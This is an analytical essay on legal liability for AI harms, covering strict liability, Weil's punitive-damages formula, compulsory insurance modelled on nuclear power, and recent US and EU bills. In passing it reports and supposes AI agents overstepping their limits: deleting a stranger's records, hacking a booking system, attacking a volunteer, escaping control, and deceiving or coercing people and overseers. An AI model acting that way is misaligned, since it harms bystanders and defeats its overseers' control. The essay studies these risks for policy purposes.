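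Weil focuses on the most advanced models. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing them to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. In the AXRP interview, he says strict liability should apply to training and deploying systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals. He thinks courts have the power to apply it this way, but he doesn't expect them to do so until they are persuaded that AI is very dangerous.

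Catastrophe matters here because § 20 requires a highly significant risk of physical harm. Deleted records and bad recipes would hardly qualify, but a small chance of an enormous disaster might. The significance of a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

However, the resulting liability would be limited, because § 519 of the Restatement (Second) extends strict liability only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If the danger is that AI systems will escape human control, an agent that breaks into a neighboring account is arguably a small instance of it. The clinic might therefore win, but a patient who followed a chatbot's mistaken medical advice probably wouldn't. The cost-spreading rationale applies equally to both losses, because a developer can spread either one.

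The common-usage requirement is a serious obstacle. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so whether the activity is common depends on which one the court considers. The comments to § 20 make Weil's case harder. They treat electricity transmission as common, even if only one company does it, because its wires reach most buildings. Weil could answer that the relevant activity is training or releasing a new model whose abilities nobody knows yet, which is more like starting up an experimental reactor than supplying electricity.

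Courts also distinguish between carrying on a dangerous activity and supplying the materials for it. A company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable for the damage, but the dynamite's manufacturer usually faces only product liability. In a 1990 case about a chemical spill in a rail yard, Posner, by then a federal judge, declined to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, calling abnormal dangerousness "a property not of substances, but of activities." A developer that sells access to its model resembles that manufacturer, although it may also run the model on its own servers. Weil would apply strict liability to each company in the chain whose own activity was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the rest. The doctrine fits OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident better than it fits the developer in the clinic's case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

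Judges would also have to decide which models are dangerous enough for strict liability. The same model may translate letters and find security flaws. A threshold based on a model's size is easy to apply, but a Lawfare article on liability for frontier developers warns that such a rule can quickly become too narrow as smaller models gain dangerous abilities. A threshold based on measured abilities would track the danger better, but developers would have a reason not to run a test if a worrying result exposed them to strict liability.

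### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

Even the strictest liability can't make anyone pay after human extinction, and after lesser catastrophes it can collect compensation for only part of the damage. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore proposes charging developers for these risks in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the catastrophe the developer risked.

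In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is

(1/10,000) × 1 million × $10 million = $1 billion

from the smaller disaster, and

(1/1,000,000) × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

from extinction, or $81 billion in total. The extinction risk therefore accounts for almost all of the damages, even though it is a hundred times less likely. Valuing the lives of future generations would increase the total further, while the lower values that courts place on a lost life would reduce it.

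Weil wants developers to expect to pay this $81 billion through lawsuits over smaller incidents. The amount per incident depends on how many such incidents they expect. The last column of the table assumes that plaintiffs can collect at most $50 billion from any one judgment and that the developer recovers financially between judgments.

| Compensable incidents expected | Punitive damages per incident | Total the developer expects to pay |
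|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.81 billion | $81 billion |
| 10 | $8.1 billion | $81 billion |
| 1 | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| 0.1 | $810 billion | $5 billion |

The scheme works in theory if the developer expects 100 incidents before a catastrophe. But if the developer expects only a one in ten chance of a single incident, the court would have to award $810 billion, which it could not collect. The scheme is therefore weakest for a system that operates safely until it causes a catastrophe.

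Weil has a more precise formula for dividing the damages among plaintiffs, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024). A plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S* = *N* × (*C*_P / *C*_T) × (*E*_P / *E*_A).

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, here $81 billion. *C*_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*_T is all the compensable harm that the developer could have expected the system to cause. *E*_P is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *E*_A is the average elasticity for all the system's compensable harms.

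Suppose the expected compensable harm from the clinic's agent is $30 million, the equivalent of 100 losses like the clinic's. If the clinic's injury has an average elasticity, the clinic receives

$81 billion × ($300,000 / $30 million) × 1 = $810 million.

That is 2,700 times its actual loss. Weil suggests diverting part of punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall but not what the developer pays.

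The elasticities are meant to ensure that precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A developer that learned to prevent such deception might well reduce the risk of a system deceiving its overseers about something worse. Correcting a chatbot's mistake about a medicine would probably do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the formula would add little to the injured patient's award.

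The formula also prevents a developer from lowering its expected punitive damages by eliminating only some of the small incidents that warn of a catastrophic risk. If it reduces the expected number of incidents from 100 to 10 without reducing the catastrophic risk, the punitive damages per incident rise tenfold and the expected total stays the same. But if it eliminates all the small incidents, it escapes punitive damages entirely, even if the catastrophic risk remains. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He also accepts that the scheme wouldn't work well if developers expected few small incidents to precede a disaster.

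### Can courts estimate the risk?

A jury applying Weil's formula would have to estimate *N* as a reasonable person would have done when the developer trained or deployed the model. It couldn't raise the estimate just because something later went wrong. Weil would rely on experts and on safety tests that measure whether a model can cause a particular disaster and how likely it is to try. Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by several orders of magnitude, so the damages would too. If the chance of extinction in the example were 1 in 10 million, *N* would be $9 billion, and if it were 1 in 100,000, *N* would be $801 billion.

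*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections to the scheme. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts might not find small harms that are closely related to the large risk. Their estimates would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. The signal to developers would be so unclear that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

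Weil largely accepts the legal problem. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. He thinks judges are unlikely to change these rules and puts more hope in legislatures. He responds to the uncertainty problem by arguing that juries don't need to be accurate in each case as long as they aren't biased on average. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is.

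His reply about juries doesn't work well when developers can go bankrupt. Suppose the right award is $30 billion and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $55 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion to lose expects to pay only $12.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if juries always awarded $30 billion. The developer benefits from awards that are too low but can't pay the full amount of those that are too high, so random errors weaken deterrence even if they cancel out on average.

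Economic theory supports part of Weil's approach. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models AI products that sometimes cause ordinary accidents and may also pose an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. Making developers pay more than the harm from ordinary accidents can improve welfare by discouraging them from making their products too autonomous, even if it also reduces research. When research makes a product safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research.

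The result changes when research targets the extreme risk. In the version that The Economic Journal published in 2026, Chen and Hua find that no liability rule in their model is fully efficient in that case, and that regulating the extreme risk can work better. Intuitively, damages for ordinary accidents reward a developer for having fewer ordinary accidents, so they give it little reason to pay for research that would prevent only a catastrophe. Weil's formula would reward such research, but only if the jury could tell that *N* had fallen.

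Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability isn't enough. He calls for regulation that would let government bodies or credibly neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce the risks. Weil is less confident that regulators can say what would make a model safe, but he accepts that liability needs supplementing where small incidents are unlikely to give any warning.

### How nuclear power divides the bill

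Nuclear power has an American liability system designed for losses that one company couldn't pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant must buy insurance, and the rest of the industry contributes if the damage exceeds it. Trout and colleagues give these approximate figures:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | about $500 million |
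| Second | All nuclear operators together, after an accident | about $13 billion |
| Third | The federal government | whatever Congress approves |

For a sufficiently serious accident, operators must give up their usual defenses, so victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability at the sum of the first two layers. If losses exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to decide what further compensation is necessary, but it doesn't promise a particular amount.

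This arrangement works well for spreading losses of up to about $13.5 billion. A million deaths valued at $10 million each would be a loss of $10 trillion, more than 700 times that amount. The industry layer would also be harder to set up for AI, because a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Five developers sharing a $13 billion layer would owe $2.6 billion each, and a single flaw in a technique they all used could hurt all five at once.

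*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power stations are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies run them and an accident could cost more than ordinary compensation systems can pay. Critics had objected to the weapons comparison because governments control nuclear weapons centrally and the disasters they cause are distinct and recognizable. The paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident. An insurer can inspect a reactor and work out how its cooling might fail, but a general-purpose model could do harm in ways that nobody has thought to examine.

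### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear liability system to events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable to outsiders for such events, even if it had been careful. The law would cap its liability and require it to carry insurance.

Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what developers can lose. A legal cap set well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability that nobody could collect. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers much more careful. He expects it mainly to make them do less, and he would keep premiums affordable because AI may also bring large benefits to outsiders. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to develop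 at its current speed may see less activity as an advantage.

Compulsory insurance also deals with overconfidence. The developers that move fastest are probably those that most underestimate the danger, so the threat of a future lawsuit has the least effect on the companies that most need deterring. With compulsory insurance, a developer has to pay the premium now, even if it thinks the insurer has overestimated the risk. Weil supports compulsory insurance for the same reason. He would have a regulator set the amount of cover according to the worst harm a model could plausibly do, and allow deployment only once the developer had bought that cover. If the regulator demanded $1 trillion of cover and insurers offered at most $10 billion, this rule would amount to a ban.

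Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays. Trout argues in his later work that insurers can more than make up for this by monitoring their customers, and that they are most likely to do so for catastrophic accidents. He would therefore limit the insurance mandate to catastrophic risks. He would prefer that developers buy the insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' safety.

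Nuclear operators already have such a mutual. It requires its members to join an industry institute that inspects their plants and shares safety advice. In one case, a power company did not act on the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This suggests that peer pressure can work, but AI developers may be less willing to let one another's experts inspect their models because they compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators mostly don't.

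Neither insurers nor a mutual could pay for the largest losses. For these, Trout proposes a compulsory government program that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in regular surveys. To encourage honesty, the program would pay experts more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The government would use some of the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, with more generous matching for projects that several developers supported.

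Risk-based fees are an improvement on the nuclear program, whose fees depended mainly on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. But Weil doubts that anyone can judge a system's danger when it is first deployed, so he prefers lawsuits after an incident to a tax in advance. The fee could also be very large. At full price, it would be $81 billion for the system in the AXRP example, more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, and it would be due even if the system never caused any harm.

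The part of the fee that covers extinction wouldn't be insurance, since nobody would be left to collect a payout. Trout recognizes this and says the program can also be seen as a tax on harm to outsiders. Such a tax may be a good idea, but cost-spreading isn't a reason for it.

A catastrophe may also cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the worst AI harms could exceed any single country's ability to respond. European nuclear treaties partly address this problem by drawing compensation first from the operator, then from the country where the plant is, and then from all member countries together. Tran doubts that rival governments would easily agree on a similar arrangement for AI.

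### Which parts of Weil's scheme need a catastrophe

Someone who expects no AI catastrophe can still accept a good deal of Weil's scheme. The table separates its main parts.

| Part of the scheme | Does it depend on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| A statute making developers strictly liable for harm to strangers | No. Unpaid harm to strangers is a reason even when each loss is small. |
| Courts treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous | Mostly. Ordinary AI accidents are unlikely to meet the § 20 test. |
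| Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen | Yes. Without such a risk, *N* is zero. |
| Broader foreseeability, so that developers can't escape liability because an accident was unusual | No. |
| Higher damages for a lost life | No. Weil supports this change for other reasons too. |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if the required cover is very large. |
| Announcing the rules before the first major case | No, but it is more urgent if a catastrophe could come soon. |

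Tort damages for a death generally leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim, which Weil considers an oddity. Higher damages for a lost life would correct this. The omission affects damages in the chatbot suits over suicides as much as it would in a pandemic.

Punitive damages also have a more ordinary use. Weil relies on an argument by Polinsky and Shavell that courts should increase damages when many victims never sue. Suppose an agent deletes the records of four clinics, each of which loses $300,000, and three of them never discover whose agent was responsible. If the fourth clinic recovers its $300,000, the developer pays for a quarter of the harm. Adding $900,000 in punitive damages would make it pay for all of it. A court would have to estimate how many victims go uncompensated, which is difficult, but it wouldn't have to estimate the probability of extinction.

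Whether the case for compulsory insurance rests on catastrophic risk depends on the amount required. A requirement of $25 million for companies that sell AI agents would let the clinic collect from a small software firm that was held liable. Someone who gives no weight to catastrophe could support this for the same reason most states require drivers to carry insurance. A requirement of $10 billion or more would make sense only for a developer whose model might do that much damage.

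## What liability rule each rationale supports: current laws and bills compared

Most features of a liability law should depend on why the legislature wants developers to pay. These include how much insurance the law requires, which losses it covers, whether it protects users or strangers, and whether it applies to every AI company or only the largest. The bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 differ on all of these.

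### The rule each reason leads to

A legislature that cared only about spreading losses would write something close to workers' compensation. It would cover both users and strangers, because a ruinous loss hurts both equally, but it would leave victims to bear small losses themselves. On the earlier figures, someone with $200,000 should bear any loss below about $33,000 to $63,000 even if delivering compensation costs only 20 cents per dollar, so the law might start paying at $50,000. It would pay fixed amounts for medical bills and lost income, and little or nothing for grief. It would also require insurance, so that victims could collect from small companies. A cap on liability would make sense too, because insurers need to know the most they could lose and the government can spread larger losses more widely.

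This reasoning isn't limited to the most capable models, because a small company's AI agent can ruin a clinic too. It also doesn't require the developer to pay, as long as some insured company in the supply chain does.

The catastrophic-risk rationale supports limiting strict liability to models that could cause a catastrophe. Also limiting it to very large harms would partly defeat the purpose, because developers can't pay for the worst disasters. The law has to make them pay earlier, through compulsory insurance or through damages that exceed the harm done in smaller incidents. A developer would owe nothing under a law that starts at 100 deaths if its agent tampered with a hospital's systems and injured one patient, even if the tampering could easily have killed thousands.

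A law meant to deter harm to third parties would cover harm to non-users at any scale, with no cap or payment schedule, because a developer has little reason to prevent harm it doesn't pay for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Deterrence is a reason to make somebody pay for that, but cost-spreading isn't, since losing a place in a fitness class doesn't ruin anyone financially. The person who lost the place wouldn't sue, so a fine would probably work better than liability.

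### Bills, drafts and a European directive

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislators, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

Members of Congress have put forward at least three proposals. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents. On October 1, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described that bill as upcoming, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence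 Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would regulate chatbots as consumer products. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19, and it was before a second committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers of certain large models strictly liable for injuries to non-users. As introduced in February 2026, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead shield developers from liability for some of the largest harms.

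The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have required claimants to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and presumed a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

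| Text | Who pays | For what harm | What the victim must show besides causation | Reason given by the text or its backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Neither fault nor a defect | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and those who create the risk should bear its cost |
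| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm covered by the state's product liability law | A defect | Developers are best placed to prevent harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, distress | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defective condition | It gives companies an incentive to design safe systems |
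| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness, in Roll Call's account | Whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm done by their agents | No carelessness | Developers should be accountable for what their agents do |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers, including distributors | Injury to users | No carelessness | It would force companies to design safer chatbots |
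| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer meets the bill's conditions | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused in certain ways | Intent or recklessness | None in the text |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Manufacturers, including software developers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | A defect | It apportions the risks of modern technology fairly |

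### When ordinary accidents add up to a catastrophe

The ARCH Act seems to rest entirely on the catastrophic-risk rationale. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether these activities meet the § 20 test. It applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and whose models could cause catastrophic harm. It exempts deployers and users.

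Under the ARCH Act, the 100 deaths can come from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over 12 months rather than from a single disaster. For a developer with a billion users, that is one death per 10 million users. A chatbot that occasionally gave dangerous medical advice could cause a "catastrophe" without any single event that would make the news. A model that deleted records at 3,334 clinics in a year, at $300,000 each, would do just over $1 billion of damage, and the clinics could recover if a court counted lost data as property. Someone who gives no weight to AI catastrophe in the usual sense can still support a law that covers these cases.

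The threshold is a poor fit for cost-spreading, however, because it measures total harm rather than each victim's loss. If the model harmed only 3,000 clinics, the total would be $900 million and none of them could recover under the Act, although each would have lost just as much. A fault that did $11 of damage to each of 100 million people would qualify, even though those losses are already spread thinly.

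It also creates a problem of proof. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence. Under the ARCH Act, they wouldn't have to prove either. But the family of someone who died after following a chatbot's advice might have to show that the developer's models had also caused 99 other deaths that year. An attorney general or a class action could perhaps assemble that evidence, but a single family couldn't.

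The Act has none of the remedies that the catastrophic-risk rationale calls for in the very largest disasters. It doesn't require insurance or provide for damages above compensation. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties, but only up to $5 million per violation unless critical infrastructure is involved. A developer with $50 billion to lose would lose at most that amount, whether its model did $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion. The Act would therefore matter mostly for losses between $1 billion and what a large developer can pay, which are also the losses a developer could plausibly spread.

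One clause of the Act could make it harder to spread costs. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the Act. The drafters evidently had in mind developers that use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses. But a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify and defend the policyholder, and the clause has no exception for insurers. A court would probably not read the clause literally enough to void developers' insurance. The institute's product liability bill avoids the problem by applying the same ban only to companies in the model's supply chain.

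Developers that publish their weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. This is similar to the 18-year limit that Congress set on manufacturers' liability for small planes. Developers would know when their liability ends, but the limit doesn't help a developer that earns no revenue from its published weights pay for the damage.

### What a defect requirement does to the clinic

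The AI LEAD Act has no threshold, and its definition of AI is so broad that it may cover most software. Its definition of harm is also broad. It includes financial injury, so the clinic wouldn't have to persuade a court that deleted files were property, which is a real obstacle under ordinary negligence law. The volunteer whom a coding agent publicly attacked could sue over damage to his reputation.

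It is less clear whether the clinic would win. The bill lets victims recover for careless design, but the developer in this case was careful. It also lets them recover when a product is in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the developer "exercised all possible care." That wording largely follows § 402A. However, the bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. The developer could argue that its agent's behavior was therefore part of the design, so the clinic must prove carelessness and identify a reasonable alternative design. The clinic could answer that the strict liability provision would then cover almost nothing. The bill doesn't settle this question, which determines whether it is mainly a strict liability law or a negligence law.

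The clinic would have some help proving a defect because, as in *Escola*, a court could infer one if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The clinic also needn't have bought anything from the developer.

Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, courts would judge a model by how well people could control it, how thoroughly the developer tested it and how well it guarded against misuse. An agent that can leave its user's account and delete a stranger's files without anybody's approval would do badly on control, though careful testing would count in the developer's favor. If a developer failed to keep its safety records for six years, the court might infer that the missing records would have hurt its case. That should help victims who suspect carelessness but can't get evidence from inside the company. It would help a clinic less if the developer had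 tested the model well and kept good records.

The clinic would get nothing under Europe's new directive, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A patient who received the wrong drug because the records were missing could claim for the injury if the agent was defective. Courts can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defense. An AI developer is more likely than a toaster manufacturer to have this defense. Vladeck's driverless car, which hits a pedestrian for reasons engineers can't find, might therefore be a hard case even under a directive commonly called strict.

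### Users in New Jersey, strangers in Washington

New Jersey's A5607 would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that their products don't injure users. According to Giella, providers could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The parents in *Raine* would have an easier case under such a law. The family of the woman whose son killed her might not, because the son was the user. The clinic wouldn't be covered.

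The CLAIM Act would help people whom the New Jersey bill leaves out. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both the Act and the Rhode Island bill are close to the rule that Weil's externality argument supports.

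Cost-spreading gives no reason to favor either users or strangers. Weil's argument favors protecting strangers first, and so does Manning's finding that customers may not value the insurance. But many users, especially teenagers, don't know the risks, and a family that loses a child hasn't consented to them. New Jersey could reasonably protect both groups. A second bill there, A5090, would instead impose penalties of $20,000 per violation and excuse companies that made reasonable efforts. It would deter some harm but wouldn't replace anyone's lost income.

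The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower. As Roll Call describes it, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, so neither a careful developer, like the clinic's, nor a somewhat careless one would owe anything. Stanciuc describes a lower bar, under which a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking capabilities. Either version would matter, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is hard to prove that anyone intended what an agent did on its own. Hugging Face might benefit if it could show that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The senators' rationale is deterrence; Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want companies to have more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

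The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The timing may be a coincidence, but separating the two makes sense because a strict liability rule for harm done by AI agents doesn't also have to address the risk of extinction.

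### Illinois would protect developers above the threshold

SB 3444 uses nearly the same numbers as the ARCH Act but reaches the opposite result. It covers harm that a frontier model causes or makes possible through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer wouldn't be liable for such harm if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol.

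A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore be better off doing more damage. If its agent broke into a hospital's systems and killed 99 people, a negligence suit could cost it $990 million, at $10 million per life. If one more person died, it would owe nothing. A careful drafter could make this drop in liability gradual, but the people hurt in the biggest disasters would still have no claim.

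The best argument for such a law is that immunity can persuade developers to be more open. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a "carrot" because developers accept audits and disclosure in exchange for protection from lawsuits. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* finds milder versions in other states, where bills would protect companies that follow recognized risk-management practices. But immunity is a large concession to make for a published safety protocol, since a legislature can simply require publication.

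SB 3444 would also protect developers without requiring them to put up any money. Price-Anderson limits what nuclear operators pay, but it requires insurance and industry contributions that would provide billions of dollars for victims. An advocate of cost-spreading could accept a liability shield for losses too large for developers to pay, but only if a public fund or an insurance pool paid the victims.

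### Support, opposition and the White House

The Trump administration favors using liability to keep AI safe but opposes most new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate."

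Existing law mostly doesn't provide strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards for reasonable care are still developing. But Calo expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University also considers the common law flexible enough to deal with AI, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability when he testified at Hawley's hearing.

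AI companies have been less specific about liability. According to Roll Call, industry executives signed a statement at the White House in September that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding," but a moral obligation would not entitle a clinic that needs $300,000 to compensation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but did not mention liability.

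Opponents worry mostly about innovation. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy. Republican senators at Hawley's hearing warned against falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this concern by letting victims recover from the company that deployed a foreign developer's model if a court can't reach the developer. An American firm therefore couldn't escape liability by switching to a Chinese model. American developers would still face costs at home that their foreign rivals wouldn't face elsewhere.

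Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects to different liability rules in every state, which he thinks would hurt smaller developers most. In a debate with Weil, he also argued that it is premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. His first objection is a good reason for a federal law, though the AI LEAD Act would still let states go further. The second is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because a court can't easily apply a negligence rule if it doesn't know what reasonable care means for an AI developer. It can still find out whether an agent deleted the clinic's files.

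Supporters of the bills come from different political camps. In *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, the Center for Humane Technology backs that bill because it wants companies to treat safety as a standard feature. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill's text to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that works with businesses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America helped write the model for New Jersey's A5607. Their case rests on suicides, scams and emotional dependence, and doesn't depend on catastrophic risk.

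### Does any of these texts rely on cost-spreading?

None of the reasons in the table refers to developers' ability to spread losses through their prices. The ARCH Act comes closest, with its first finding that frontier AI can do damage on a scale that "no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb or insure against." Traynor made a similar point about Gladys Escola's injury, but he added that the manufacturer could insure against it, and the Act contains no such claim about developers. The Future of Life Institute's summary makes such a claim harder to defend, because it describes losses that no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb," and developers can't buy cover for losses that insurers can't absorb. The Act's finding supports treating frontier AI as dangerous, but not the idea that developers would spread the losses well.

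In the AI LEAD Act, Congress would declare that unpredictable liability threatens the finances of individuals and industries, especially small businesses, and affects taxpayers. That is at least a concern about who pays for losses, but the bill's solution is to make the liability rule clearer, not to spread losses more widely. In their announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the sponsors emphasize safe design, and Hawley asks why AI should be treated differently from a defective toy car.

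The European directive's recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. "Apportion" could mean spreading, but the phrase fits at least as well with Keating's argument that those who profit from a risk should bear its costs. The directive has also become less like a cost-spreading scheme, because the new version drops two limits. The 1985 version excluded the first 500 euros of property damage and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items at 70 million euros or more.

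Most of these proposals would still make sense to someone who gives no weight to catastrophe. The New Jersey bill, the CLAIM Act, the AI LEAD Act, the Rhode Island bill and the European directive all deal with ordinary injuries or harm by ordinary agents. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with hacking that has already happened. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill covers only models powerful enough to do serious harm, but a single death or serious injury meets that threshold. The ARCH Act would make sense to this person mainly because small accidents can add up to its thresholds. The Illinois shield is the exception, because someone who expects no catastrophes should see little reason to protect developers from lawsuits over them.

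Congress could amend the AI LEAD Act to make it a cost-spreading law. The bill already covers users, strangers and financial losses, and it lets victims claim against the deployer when the developer is insolvent. Congress would have to remove the need to prove carelessness or a defect for serious losses, exclude small losses, replace awards for distress with a payment schedule, and require small companies to carry insurance. The developer would then pay the clinic's $300,000 without a trial about whether its tests were good enough, but the Davos man would still bear his 4,000-euro loss himself.
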